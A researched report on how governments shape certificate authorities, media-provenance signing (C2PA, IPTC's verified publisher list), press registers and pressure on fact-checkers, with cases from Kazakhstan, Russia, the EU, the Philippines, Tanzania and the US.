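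Kazakhstan kept using its own certificates to intercept web traffic. OONI's *Kazakhstan* (2024), a study by a group that measures internet censorship, found seven intermediate certificates, under four different roots, in use between June 2023 and June 2024. Nineteen internet providers used the same certificate, which suggests coordination. The targets included news media, human rights sites and tools for getting around censorship. A browser that doesn't trust these certificates will show a warning or refuse to load the page. This keeps the government from secretly reading the traffic, but the interception still mostly works as a way of blocking sites, because browser makers can't make providers deliver the traffic.

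### Russia's national certificate authority, 2022 to today

Russia had a more practical reason to create a national CA. Böck reported that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western CAs including DigiCert and Sectigo revoked Russian organisations' certificates or refused to issue new ones. In March, the Ministry of Digital Development launched its own CA, which offered site owners free certificates within five working days. Only the Yandex browser and the smaller Atom recognised it, according to TechRadar's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions*.

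Many security specialists expected Russia to use its CA for this kind of interception, also called a "man-in-the-middle" (MitM) attack. In *Russia preparing for MitM* (2022), a discussion on a Mozilla mailing list, participants examined a certificate that the Russian CA had issued for VTB, a large bank. One of them pointed out that VTB was probably under sanctions and might have asked for the certificate. The certificate alone could not show whether Russia was preparing to intercept traffic, because the same root can be used to keep a bank's website running or to impersonate Gmail.

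Most sites avoided the Russian state CA until 2026. That June, GlobalSign began revoking the certificates of Russian companies under EU sanctions. GlobalSign is owned by a Japanese group but registered in Belgium, according to ServerNews' *Удостоверяющий центр GlobalSign начал отзыв EV-сертификатов у российских компаний, находящихся под санкциями* (2026). Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) tracked several large banks as they looked for a replacement. They first went to HARICA, a Greek academic CA, which initially refused to revoke their certificates. HARICA argued that the certificates identified only a domain and that it was not "the competent authority" to decide who was under sanctions. By 27 July, the Greek supervisory body appeared to have confirmed that the certificates were revoked, and it referred the case to Greece's sanctions unit. The banks moved to China's TrustAsia within days. By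 3 August, seven of them, including Sber and VTB, had switched at least some of their sites to the Russian state CA.

By November, foreign CAs had revoked about 11,000 certificates belonging to 1,300 Russian organisations, according to CNews' *Chrome и Firefox перестанут открывать еще 11 тысяч российских сайтов. Лишают SSL-сертификатов* (2026). GlobalSign was preparing further revocations that could affect dozens more.

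These revocations show that European as well as American sanctions can cut off certificate holders on a large scale, which had been only a theoretical part of the risk to C2PA. Media signers might also find revocation harder to resist than the banks did. HARICA could at least argue that its certificates named only domains, whereas a C2PA certificate names a product or company whose legal identity the CA has checked.

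No major browser trusts the Russian root, so the ministry asks people to install it by hand and describes this as safe, according to Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026). But once someone has installed the root to reach their bank, the state CA can also issue a certificate that their browser will accept for a false copy of their email provider or a news site. Russia's internet providers already carry state-controlled equipment that can inspect and redirect traffic. The government therefore has both the certificates and the network access needed for interception, at least for people who have installed the root or use a browser that includes it.

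Some Russians may trust the state CA without having made either choice, because phone apps can carry their own trust lists. In *Beyond OS Trust Stores*, Tolley, Morse and Crandall (2026) examined 1,394 Android apps from RuStore, a Russian app store, and found the state CA's certificates in 399 of them, or 28.6%. The share was much higher among popular apps, and apps with the certificates accounted for 81.4% of all downloads of the top 100. Many unrelated apps stored the same certificate under the same file name, so it probably came from shared software components.

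Tolley and colleagues inspected the apps' files but did not monitor their traffic. An app may contain a certificate and never use it, and only 130 of the 399 apps explicitly defined their own trusted CAs in their security settings. Russia has built the means to intercept traffic using its root certificate and is pressing people to accept them, but there is no public evidence so far that it has intercepted traffic this way.

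Russia is turning this pressure into a legal requirement. In July 2026, it gave its national CA a formal legal basis, and the FSB, its domestic security service, is to keep a register of browsers that must include the CA's certificates, according to CNews' *ФСБ создаст реестр браузеров, обязанных устанавливать российские сертификаты безопасности* (2026). A draft decree from November would also have the CA certify that Russian software is genuine and unaltered, according to Открытые системы's *Минцифры предлагает реформу системы по выдаче сертификатов безопасности* (2026). The decree does not cover photographs, but a CA that already certifies websites and software would not need much new technology to certify cameras.

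### The EU's dispute over Article 45

The European Union has also tried to influence which certificates browsers accept, through publicly debated legislation. Since 2014, its eIDAS regulation on electronic identification has provided for "qualified" website certificates, which confirm the person or company behind a site. CAs need approval from a national supervisory body to issue them. In 2021, the European Commission proposed changing Article 45 to require browsers to recognise these certificates and show the owner's identity.

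The European Commission argued that people should be able to see who runs a website. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) still describes the certificates as essential for trust and transparency online. Supporters also objected that browser makers, most of them American, could overrule CAs that European authorities had approved. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, argued that approved European providers should not have to join the browsers' root programmes.

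Hundreds of security researchers opposed the plan in an open letter in November 2023. They feared that any member state could approve a CA that browsers throughout the EU would have to trust. If that CA helped its government intercept traffic, a browser maker might be unable to remove it quickly or demand stricter security than the law did. Critics also doubted that displaying an owner's name would help. A speaker on a panel that the Internet Society recorded in 2024 said that browsers had dropped a similar display around 2018 because it wasn't achieving its purpose.

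The final law, the European Union's *eIDAS Regulation* (2024), kept the duty to recognise the certificates and display the identity. Browser makers can act against particular certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach, but they must notify the authorities. If the supervisory body investigates and leaves the certificates' status intact, it can ask the browser maker to end its measures. A recital in the law's explanatory introduction also preserves browser makers' freedom to choose how they protect and encrypt web traffic. Recitals guide how courts read a law but cannot override its articles, so this one does not fully answer the researchers' concern.

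The technical rules offer a way around the problem by allowing a qualified certificate to be bound to an ordinary one. An ordinary certificate from a CA in the browser's root store can then secure the connection, while the qualified certificate supplies only the website owner's name. A dishonest state-approved CA could name a false owner, but it could not use that certificate to read the traffic. These rules apply from 6 January 2027, so nobody has yet tested how browser makers and supervisory bodies will handle a serious disagreement. No EU government is known to have intercepted traffic with a qualified certificate.

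The EU and Russia are both using law to get certificates from state-approved certificate authorities into browsers. The European law leaves browser makers in charge of encryption and gives them a procedure for objecting. In Russia, a security service controls the register of browsers, and the state also controls inspection equipment on the network. Despite these large differences, a government wanting to impose a national trust list for media could cite either as a precedent.

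A European-style compromise would also be harder to find for media. On the web, separating identity from encryption limits the damage that a bad CA can do. A media certificate only identifies the signer, so if a government can make validators accept a false identity, no second certificate limits the damage.

### What Certificate Transparency can detect

After the CNNIC incident, Google expected the Chinese CA to adopt Certificate Transparency before it could return to Chrome. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the certificates CAs issue. Website owners search the logs for certificates in their names that they did not order.

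A CA sends each new certificate to several logs, usually before issuing the final version. Each log returns a signed receipt, and the main browsers reject certificates that lack enough receipts. To stop a log from quietly deleting or changing an entry, the system requires it to arrange the hashes of all its certificates in a tree. The log hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top. Changing one certificate changes the top hash. A log with n entries can prove that it contains a particular certificate by supplying about log₂(n) hashes, or about 30 for a billion certificates.

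Such logs would have made the DigiNotar attack much harder to hide. The hackers would have had to either log the false Google certificate, where Google could see it, or present it without receipts and have browsers reject it. Even before browsers widely enforced logging, Grooten (2015) argued in *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store* that the quick discovery of the CNNIC certificates showed that the web's CA system was good at correcting its errors, despite its theoretical weaknesses.

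The logs do not prevent a CA from issuing a false certificate, though, and an attacker can use one until somebody notices it and browser makers respond. The logs also don't help much when people install a government's root themselves, because browsers generally don't require receipts for certificates under those roots. Kazakhstan had sent text messages about its certificate, so it had no need to hide it from a log. Nor do the logs show when someone has stolen the key to a genuine certificate, or when a government has forced a CA to refuse an honest customer.

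### Who could refuse a government's media certificate?

Kazakhstan's plan depended on software it did not control. A few foreign companies made most of the browsers its citizens used, and each could block the certificate with an update. For media, C2PA could keep a government's CA off its trust list, but most people never open a validator that uses that list. They see pictures on social media, in messaging apps and on news sites, whose owners decide whether to check signatures and what to display.

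The largest platforms could still refuse to use a national trust list, but they would have less reason to than browser makers did. A hostile web CA puts users' passwords and private messages at risk, and more than half of the domains Kazakhstan intercepted belonged to Google. Misleading labels from a hostile media CA would affect some pictures, perhaps in only one country, and a platform might accept them if refusing the list meant losing access to that country.

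A government might not need the foreign platforms. Russia has its own popular browser, which includes the national root certificate, and many domestic apps already include Russia's certificates. A national media trust list could spread the same way, through a software component that developers add to their apps for other reasons. This is an inference from the RuStore study, and nobody has reported it happening with media.

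Rejecting a media CA would also have less effect than rejecting a web CA. When a browser rejects a certificate, it shows a warning or doesn't load the page, so Kazakhstan's citizens could tell that something was wrong when a website failed to load. A validator that rejects a media CA still displays the picture, with a less favourable label that the viewer may not notice.

Browser makers also have much more experience judging CAs in public. Mozilla requires CAs to follow its public forum, where people can discuss requests to join its root store. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced further requirements from July, meant to let auditors and outsiders understand how each CA works. Open discussion makes it harder for a government to get a CA accepted quietly. It cannot prevent political disputes, as CNNIC's case showed, but it lets outsiders examine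 the reasons.

### Would anyone notice a false media signature?

False web certificates can be discovered in several ways. The real website's owner knows which certificates it ordered, and an interceptor has to show the false one to every victim, any of whom could save a copy. With media signing, there are fewer chances to discover a false certificate. Suppose a ministry forces a listed CA to issue a certificate in the name of a well-known camera maker, then uses it to sign an AI-generated picture of demonstrators attacking the police. The ministry has to do this only once, in private. Validators would report the picture as Trusted, and the camera maker would have no reason to know it existed.

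One possible remedy is a public log of media certificates, which could alert the camera maker to a certificate it had not ordered. But the ministry could instead exploit a fault in a genuine camera, as Horshack did with his Nikon, to sign a false picture with a real, logged certificate. Nobody would then have reason to investigate the signature unless they already doubted the scene.

Signed media can give investigators more evidence than web interception, which can leave little once the connection ends. A signed file keeps its certificate for as long as someone has a copy with the manifest intact. If the ministry's forgery came to light years later, researchers could look for other files signed with the same key and show which CA had issued the certificate, although not who had ordered it to.

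The web's remedies for a bad CA are harder to apply to media. A website can replace a revoked certificate in days, as the Russian banks repeatedly did, but a photographer cannot return to last year's demonstration to take and sign the picture again. Google could limit ANSSI to French domains, but a photograph has no domain. C2PA could perhaps restrict a national CA to signers from its own country. That would protect foreign signers from impersonation, but the CA could still vouch for false pictures of events at home, where its government has the strongest motive to forge them.

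The comparison with the web is weakest when the danger is that a government will exclude a legitimate certificate authority. In most of the web cases, browser makers protected people by refusing certificates that could help someone spy on them. The photographer at the demonstration may face a different problem, because her government could keep her camera's certificate authority off a national list. To help her, American or European browser makers would have to get software in her country to accept her camera's certificate, which they can't do by rejecting the government's.

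## Who decides which news publishers are verified?

C2PA's certificates identify cameras and programs, so readers who want to know whether a newspaper vouches for the protest photograph need a second certificate and a second list. The best-developed list of verified publishers belongs to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a London-based non-profit that sets technical standards for the news industry and has members from 22 countries. No ministry approves the entries, but the checks behind them rely on company registers, which governments keep.

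### How a newspaper gets onto the IPTC list

Publishers could once sign C2PA manifests in their own names. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* now reserves that signature for the tool that made or edited the file, and refers publishers to specifications from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). Under these specifications, a newspaper signs a statement of its identity with its own certificate and adds the statement to the manifest. According to IPTC (2026), CAWG requires every compliant validator to support the Verified News Publishers List as one of the mechanisms for checking these certificates. IPTC therefore influences what other organisations' software reports.

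For the newspaper in the example, the process has five steps:

1. **Application.** The newspaper gives its registered name and address and declares that it produces news. On IPTC's form, news must make up at least 5% of its weekly output of longer articles, images, or minutes of audio and video. The application must come from an authorised officer, such as a board member or someone the board has chosen.
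2. **Credential.** IPTC confirms the newspaper's identity and issues a credential that lasts one year. In the programme's first phase, this could simply be an email from IPTC's managing director.
3. **Certificate.** The newspaper obtains a certificate from one of five eligible CAs: DigiCert, D-Trust, GlobalSign, SSL.com or Trufo. It can do this before it has the credential. A technical annex allows other routes in some cases.
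4. **Listing.** IPTC checks that the name on the certificate matches the credential and that no other listed organisation uses it, then adds the certificate to the list.
5. **Signing.** The newspaper signs its pictures. A validator that supports the list can confirm that the certificate is on it and check for revocation.

The certificate must belong to the newspaper alone. IPTC's certificate policy, updated on 2 November 2026, bars a software company from listing one certificate that it uses to sign for several customers, because all of them would then count as verified publishers.

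IPTC estimates that certificates cost between hundreds and the low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of a publisher's spending to go on fitting the signing system into its newsroom.

A small newspaper in a country without IPTC members could wait longer for IPTC's approval than a large broadcaster, for reasons unrelated to its journalism. In its credential policy, last updated in December 2024, IPTC described applications as "not currently open". It said it would choose among applicants partly by how easily it could prove their identity and whether its list of verified publishers already served their market. It noted that proving identity might be easier for its own members. By July 2026 IPTC was inviting any news publisher to apply, but it still had to approve each one.

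Established publishers also help to run the programme. At the launch, IPTC (2024) named Judy Parnall of the BBC, one of the first publishers on the list, as the lead of its working group on media provenance advocacy. There is no evidence that established publishers have kept anyone out, but IPTC approves each applicant, and its members may include the applicant's competitors.

### Five certificate authorities, one of them state-owned

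The list began in 2024 with one certificate authority, Truepic. In July 2026 IPTC was endorsing four others, and by November it had added D-Trust, a Berlin company. According to Bundesdruckerei's *Group structure*, D-Trust belongs to the Bundesdruckerei Group, and the German federal government directly owns all of the group's parent company. A government-owned company can therefore issue certificates to news publishers, including those that report on that government.

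State ownership is not evidence that ministers influence individual certificates, and the design limits what they could gain by trying. If D-Trust refused a German newspaper for political reasons, the newspaper could go to DigiCert in Utah or SSL.com in Texas. If D-Trust issued a certificate in a newspaper's name to an intelligence agency, the agency would still have to get it past IPTC, which compares each certificate with a credential that IPTC itself has issued. Impersonating a publisher therefore requires either failures at both the CA and IPTC or the theft of the publisher's key, whereas one bad CA is enough to impersonate a website.

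Honest publishers, however, need both IPTC and a CA to cooperate. A government that wants a newspaper off the list needs to influence either IPTC or every CA willing to serve that newspaper. Changing a fact that every CA has to check would affect all five at once.

### How a publisher can lose its place

IPTC can withdraw the credential, and the CA can revoke the certificate. IPTC's credential policy gives three examples of grounds for withdrawal: the publisher's details don't match the organisation listed, someone else is using its certificate or key, or the publisher asks to leave. IPTC tries to allow 30 days to fix the problem before it withdraws the credential and asks the CA to revoke the certificate, but it can shorten or skip this period in safety-critical cases.

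Under the November 2026 policy, IPTC removes certificates from the list only in exceptional circumstances, for example if it added one by mistake, or if it has withdrawn a credential and the CA refuses to revoke the certificate. Expired certificates stay on the list so that validators can still check old pictures. Revoked certificates can stay too, and IPTC tells validators not to trust a certificate unconditionally just because it is on the list. This arrangement is sensible for archives, but it depends on validators checking for revocation, which some C2PA validators did badly in Nikon's case.

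An apparently older version of IPTC's credential policy let IPTC revoke credentials and certificates "for any reason". The December 2024 version drops those words, which gives publishers more protection. But its list of grounds for revocation is still open-ended, because it says the grounds "can include" those listed, and the committee can change the rules by a vote.

### Verifying identity without judging journalism

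When IPTC launched the list, it said it would confirm only that publishers were "who they say they are", not that they were truthful or trustworthy. It also promised not to revoke certificates for editorial reasons. Neither the credential policy nor the certificate policy explicitly includes that promise.

There is a good case for such a narrow test, because impersonation is a real problem. From 2022, the Russian influence campaign Doppelganger copied the websites of news publishers including *Der Spiegel*, *Bild* and *The Guardian* to spread false articles. A publisher's signature would help expose such copies without anyone having to judge the articles. If IPTC did judge journalism, governments, advertisers and rival publishers would all have a reason to lobby it, and every refusal would look political. The present rules give a ministry no grounds to challenge a newspaper's verification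 by calling its reporting biased.

The objection is that a propaganda outlet can also prove its identity. A state television channel that broadcasts fabricated stories about the protest would easily pass the 5% test, because the test measures how much news a publisher produces, not how accurate it is. Its signed videos could then carry the same indicator as the newspaper's photograph. Many viewers would probably read "verified news publisher" as a recommendation, and IPTC's own wording encourages this. IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* describes the lists as covering "trusted news organisations worldwide", the claim IPTC had disowned at the launch.

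A verified signature on a propaganda channel's video has some value, because the channel could not easily deny having published it. That benefit depends on a label that names the channel, since a tick without a name would help the channel more than the viewer.

### Which state-owned outlets are on the list?

IPTC's page about the list names eight publishers: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, the French news agency AFP, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and Ireland's RTÉ. Six of the eight are public broadcasters. France Télévisions, CBC/Radio-Canada and RTÉ are wholly state-owned, and the German federal budget funds Deutsche Welle. The BBC and WDR are public bodies funded mainly by household fees.

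State ownership is therefore common on the list, but none of the listed outlets has a government that openly directs its news. All six broadcasters have legal protections for their editorial independence, although people in each country argue about how well these work. IPTC doesn't test for such protections, so this pattern reflects which publishers applied and which ones IPTC processed first. All eight publishers are in western Europe or Canada, so a hostile government could present the list as a Western club.

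IPTC's application form doesn't show whether outlets such as Russia's RT could join. Its country menu includes Russia, China, Belarus and North Korea, but also Antarctica and uninhabited Bouvet Island, so it looks like a standard list rather than a policy on who is eligible.

Sanctions would probably affect which publishers are verified more than IPTC's rules would. The EU and the United States have both sanctioned organisations behind RT, and GlobalSign has already revoked certificates of Russian companies under EU sanctions. DigiCert, SSL.com, GlobalSign and D-Trust would probably all have to refuse RT a certificate. A state broadcaster that is not under sanctions could qualify. In that case, Western governments would be doing some of the editorial filtering that IPTC has declined to do, by choosing which outlets to sanction.

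### Could a company register give a government a veto?

Under IPTC's certificate policy, a CA is eligible only if it checks that a publisher is "a real organisation registered in a supported jurisdiction". Without this check, anyone could invent a newspaper and get a certificate for it. But the policy doesn't list the supported jurisdictions, so a CA that finds a country's records unreliable, or can't do business there, could presumably exclude every publisher in it.

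It may also give governments an indirect veto. This is an inference, and no government is publicly known to have used the IPTC list this way. If the government in the example wanted to stop the newspaper from signing its pictures of the police, it could tell the company registrar to strike off the newspaper's publisher, perhaps over late accounts or a foreign shareholder. When the certificate came up for renewal, the CA would find no registered company and refuse. It might also revoke the existing certificate under its own rules. IPTC could then decide that the newspaper's details no longer match its credential and start the 30-day period. Nobody would have mentioned the pictures, and IPTC would have kept its promise not to act for editorial reasons.

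Switching to another CA would not help much, because all five have to make the same check. The newspaper could register a company abroad, as exiled newspapers often do, but 30 days is a short time to set one up, prove its identity and obtain a new credential and certificate. Pictures from before the strike-off might still be accepted, since the old certificate would normally stay on the list. If the CA had revoked it, though, some validators might reject those pictures too.

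The damage could be greater if a newspaper follows IPTC's advice. To protect sources, IPTC recommends that publishers strip all earlier C2PA data from a picture and sign it again at publication. This removes the camera's signature, so the newspaper's identity becomes the main link between the published photograph and anyone accountable. Without a certificate, the newspaper could still sign through a conforming program, but the signature would identify only the program.

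### Rappler's six-year fight over its registration

The Philippine news website Rappler shows how such a case could unfold. Rappler had reported extensively on killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs, and Duterte had publicly accused it of being American-owned. In January 2018, the country's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked its certificate of incorporation. The Philippine constitution allows only Filipinos to own mass media, and the SEC found that Rappler had broken this rule by selling depositary receipts, a kind of financial interest, to the American investor Omidyar Network. Rappler replied that the receipts gave Omidyar no ownership or control.

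Omidyar donated its receipts to Rappler's Filipino managers a month later. The Court of Appeals told the SEC to consider whether the donation solved the problem, but the SEC confirmed the revocation in June 2022, in the last days of Duterte's presidency. In July 2024, the Court of Appeals overturned the SEC's orders and told it to restore Rappler's registration.

Rappler kept publishing throughout because the order had not taken final effect while it appealed. A CA assessing the company in 2018 would have had to choose between acting on the SEC's order and waiting for the courts. Rappler could have kept a certificate for the whole period if the CA had waited, but would have gone without one for about six and a half years before winning if the CA had acted on the order. IPTC's policies don't specify how to treat an appeal. A rule that contested deregistrations have no effect until the final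 judgment would remove much of the danger in countries with working courts.

The case also shows why a CA cannot simply ignore governments that dislike the press. The ownership rule predated the dispute, and Rappler's financing raised a real legal question under it. A clerk at a CA in Texas or Berlin would have had little basis for deciding whether the SEC was enforcing company law or punishing a critic.

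### Registers that brand, burden or suspend

Other governments have used registers designed specifically for media, which work differently from striking off a company.

Russia's justice ministry keeps a register of "foreign agents". When the law began in 2012, it covered non-profits that received foreign money. It later expanded to media and individuals, and since December 2022 it has applied to anyone the ministry considers to be under foreign influence, even without foreign funding. People and outlets on the register must attach a notice of their status to what they publish, and since 2024 advertisers may not buy space from them. Their reports can still circulate, since listing is not itself a ban. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in October 2024 that the system violated freedom of expression, among other rights. Russia had by then left the Council of Europe and was not complying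 with the court's judgments.

A second Russian register covers popular social media pages. Since November 2024, anyone whose page has more than 10,000 followers has had to give identifying details to the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor. Unregistered pages may not carry advertising or ask for donations, and the law restricts reposting from them. Someone who runs a page of this size anonymously and publishes protest footage must therefore either identify themselves to the state or lose income and reach. Roskomnadzor could use these details to give registered pages a media-signing certificate from Russia's national CA, though there is no evidence that it plans to.

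Tanzania went further and required licences. Rules from 2018 made bloggers and online news outlets pay about $900 in fees to start, more than many of them earned. Large outlets could afford the fees, but the communications regulator can also suspend a licence. In October 2024, it suspended the online licences of the company behind *The Citizen* newspaper for 30 days over an animated video about people who had disappeared or been killed. In September 2025, less than two months before a general election, it suspended the licence of JamiiForums, a discussion site known for exposing corruption, for 90 days. It accused the site of publishing misleading material that insulted the president.

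Temporary suspensions are an especially effective way to undermine a system of verified publishers. A 90-day suspension can cover an election and may end before the outlet gets a court hearing. If Tanzania had supplied the list that phones used to recognise publishers, JamiiForums could have gone from verified to unknown overnight, then regained its verified status after the vote.

Democratic governments also decide who counts as press, though usually to grant access rather than permission to publish. In October 2025, the US Department of Defense told reporters that they could lose their Pentagon badges if officials judged them a security risk, which could include seeking information that the department had not approved for release. Most large news organisations, including Fox News and *The New York Times*, refused the rules and handed in their badges. They could still publish, so this was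 much less severe than a suspended licence in Tanzania. But someone might build a publisher register from government press accreditation because it is convenient and looks official. If such a register had existed then, most of the best-known American newsrooms would have dropped out of part of it in a single week.

Inclusion on IPTC's list doesn't directly depend on a press card, a media licence or a clean record with a regulator. A publisher only has to exist as a legal entity, which is the least a verifier can reasonably require. Rappler came close to losing its legal existence.

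### Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act

The EU takes another approach, in which publishers declare themselves to be media and platforms decide whether to believe them. Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act has applied since August 2025 to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Such a platform must let a publisher declare that it:

- is a media service and discloses its ownership;
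- is editorially independent of EU governments, political parties and foreign states;
- answers to a media regulator or follows a widely recognised system of self-regulation in at least one EU country;
- doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review.

If the platform accepts the declaration, it must explain why before it suspends or restricts the publisher's content for breaking its terms, and normally give the publisher 24 hours to reply. The platform can still suspend or restrict the content afterwards, and these duties don't cover some removals, such as those for illegal content.

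The independence requirement is the clearest difference from IPTC. France Télévisions can declare itself independent even though the state owns it, whereas a channel that takes orders from a ministry would have to lie to do so. Critics of Article 18 expected some to lie, and warned that self-declaration would help propaganda outlets delay moderation. A platform can refuse a declaration it doubts, but this lets companies such as Meta and Google decide, and they may care more about avoiding disputes with governments than about a small newspaper's status.

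Governments can influence verification through the regulator. When a platform reasonably doubts whether a publisher is overseen by a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory system, it must ask the body concerned. A ruling party that had filled its national regulator with loyalists could use the regulator's reply to cast doubt on a critical newspaper. The newspaper could still qualify through membership of an independent press council, if its country had a recognised one. A newspaper outside the EU that no EU regulator or press council oversees doesn't qualify.

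### The Journalism Trust Initiative

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders leads the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), which examines how a newsroom works. The European Committee for Standardisation published the JTI standard in December 2019. The JTI's *Where to start* (2023) describes three stages. A publisher answers up to 130 questions about itself, publishes the answers as a transparency report, and can then have an outside auditor check them, which takes one to three months. Certification is optional, so a published report may contain only the publisher's own statements.

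The questions cover much of what IPTC leaves out. The standard's clauses, as set out by the Journalism Trust Initiative, require a state-owned publisher to name the public body that owns it and describe that body's relationship with the government. Publishers must also disclose their owners, rank their sources of income, name the political party of any board member active in one, and explain how they correct mistakes. These disclosures would give viewers a fairer basis for distinguishing a public broadcaster from a government mouthpiece. The standard still tests rules and procedures more than individual stories, so a state channel with well-written guidelines could look respectable until an auditor checked whether it followed them.

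The standard asks publishers to disclose owners' names, managers' contact details and office addresses. Disclosing these can be dangerous for a newspaper whose government arrests journalists. The standard therefore allows a publisher to withhold details that would endanger people, provided the publisher explains what it can about the reason and doesn't use safety as an excuse.

JTI also relies partly on company registers. Its questionnaire asks for official identifiers that an auditor could use to confirm the publisher's legal identity, and France Télévisions' answer, which JTI published, cites its entry in the Paris trade register. A publisher that had been removed from the register would have trouble answering that question, though an auditor who spends weeks with a newsroom is better placed than a CA's clerk to see why its registration disappeared.

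The two European systems can also work together. The Media Freedom Act's recitals mention the JTI standard as information platforms can rely on when assessing declarations. If IPTC added the JTI standard to its list as a separate signal, a validator could show who published the photograph and whether anyone had audited the newsroom. Requiring it for entry would bring back the editorial gatekeeping that IPTC set out to avoid, and exclude newspapers that cannot afford an audit or safely publish the answers.

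## How have governments treated fact-checkers?

Fact-checkers would have to establish whether the police in the protest photograph struck anyone. They depend on salaries, travel, advertisers and their reputation, all of which governments can affect. The US government has penalised people and companies that check or rate information. Russia has created its own fact-checking network, and India and Singapore have tried to give official verdicts legal force.

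### The US visa policy on "censorship"

In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners who censored Americans. Examples in an internal memo included threatening people with arrest over posts on American platforms and fining platforms that didn't comply with demands to remove content. It also covered anyone "complicit in" censorship, and their immediate families. The State Department first used the policy that July, against a Brazilian Supreme Court judge and several of his colleagues and relatives, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

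The department extended the policy to fact-checkers in December 2025. A cable told consular officers to examine applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Officers had to search résumés, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for work in fields including fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, and "trust and safety" (protecting a platform's users from abuse). If they discovered such work, they were to seek a finding that the applicant was ineligible. The government never released the cable but acknowledged it in court.

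On 23 December, Rubio barred five people from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned X's owner, Elon Musk, about penalties under EU law. The other four led private organisations. Imran Ahmed's Center for Countering Digital Hate publishes research on hate and disinformation, and Clare Melford's Global Disinformation Index had rated news sites for their risk of disinformation. Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg led HateAid, a German charity that helps victims of online abuse. Ahmed already lived in the United States as a permanent resident and needed an emergency court order to prevent his detention.

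The administration argues that this kind of work censors Americans. The argument has some merit, because Facebook reduced the reach of posts that its partner fact-checkers had rated false, under a programme that Meta ended in the United States in 2025. But Meta, a private company, chose that penalty, and the fact-checkers could not remove anything. In court, the government defended a narrower policy. Its lawyer said the policy applied only to people who helped foreign governments censor speech, and that someone who merely campaigned for a ban on misinformation had "nothing to fear".

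Judge James Boasberg compared that description with the State Department's actions and found that the government had not connected any of the private researchers and charity leaders to a foreign government's use of power. When he asked about this, the government's lawyer did not have the full records and argued that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five cases. Boasberg was not persuaded, because Rubio had publicly presented the cases as examples of the policy.

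On 14 July 2026, Boasberg ruled that the policy probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because it punished one side of a public debate. Foreigners who wanted platforms to moderate less had no comparable reason to worry. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States. He thought the Brazilian case, at least, fitted that description, and that Breton's was "at most a closer case".

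The ruling suspends the policy for everyone, including people outside the coalition of researchers that sued. But it is preliminary, and it does not restore anyone's visa or decide whether the government can deport Ahmed. Rubio can still exclude a foreigner over lawful speech under a separate power, if he personally decides that admitting them would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest and notifies Congress. On 4 November, the court ruled that the suspension covered another disputed paragraph. The case page run by the coalition's lawyers, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, lists no appeal.

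The policy affected far more than the five people it named. The coalition, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, stopped holding in-person events in the United States. Some foreign members narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and a few planned to leave the country. These accounts come from the side that sued, but the government did not seriously contest that such self-censorship would count as harm. It argued that the coalition had waited too long to go to court.

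### The Federal Trade Commission and NewsGuard

The US government has also put pressure on the income of NewsGuard, a New York company that scores the reliability of more than 35,000 publishers and sells its ratings to customers that include advertisers. In May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods, customers and communications since 2018. By January 2026, the company had handed over more than 41,000 pages, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* (2026).

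The FTC was investigating whether advertising agencies had secretly coordinated. Each agency may decide for itself where to place advertisements, but competitors that agree to withhold them from the same publishers may be running an illegal boycott. The FTC suspected that lists of unreliable publishers had made such agreements easier. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected NewsGuard's claim that the inquiry was retaliation. He pointed out that 17 such demands were outstanding, including some to agencies and trade associations that had not published anything like NewsGuard's ratings. He added that FTC staff had narrowed the demand to NewsGuard, and that NewsGuard did not claim to have changed what it published in the nine months since receiving the demand.

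These are reasonable points, but Ferguson was answering a complaint about his own motives. In November 2024, before he became chairman, he had written that NewsGuard and another group led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In his order, he describes this as an ordinary statement of enforcement priorities and treats legal costs as a normal result of any investigation, although NewsGuard said its costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, alleging that the FTC had designed the demand to "burden and bleed" the company (NewsGuard, 2026).

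An investigation can do lasting damage even if it makes no finding against anyone. A congressional subcommittee had earlier demanded documents from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was censorship. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the inquiry and private lawsuits together caused the group to lose its funding and leaders and wind down.

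Restrictions on NewsGuard's customers may matter more to it than the demand for documents. When the FTC approved the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic in September 2025, it effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. The first draft did not include that condition, according to R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, had sent the FTC a 14-page comment asking it to cover NewsGuard.

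In April 2026, the FTC reached a similar settlement with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars them from directing clients' spending according to views about a publisher's accuracy or its "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the client explicitly asks. The FTC then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's documents, saying the settlement had resolved the issue. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made its position worse by spreading the restriction to more of its potential customers. Individual advertisers can still ask for the ratings, but agencies can no longer offer them as a standard precaution.

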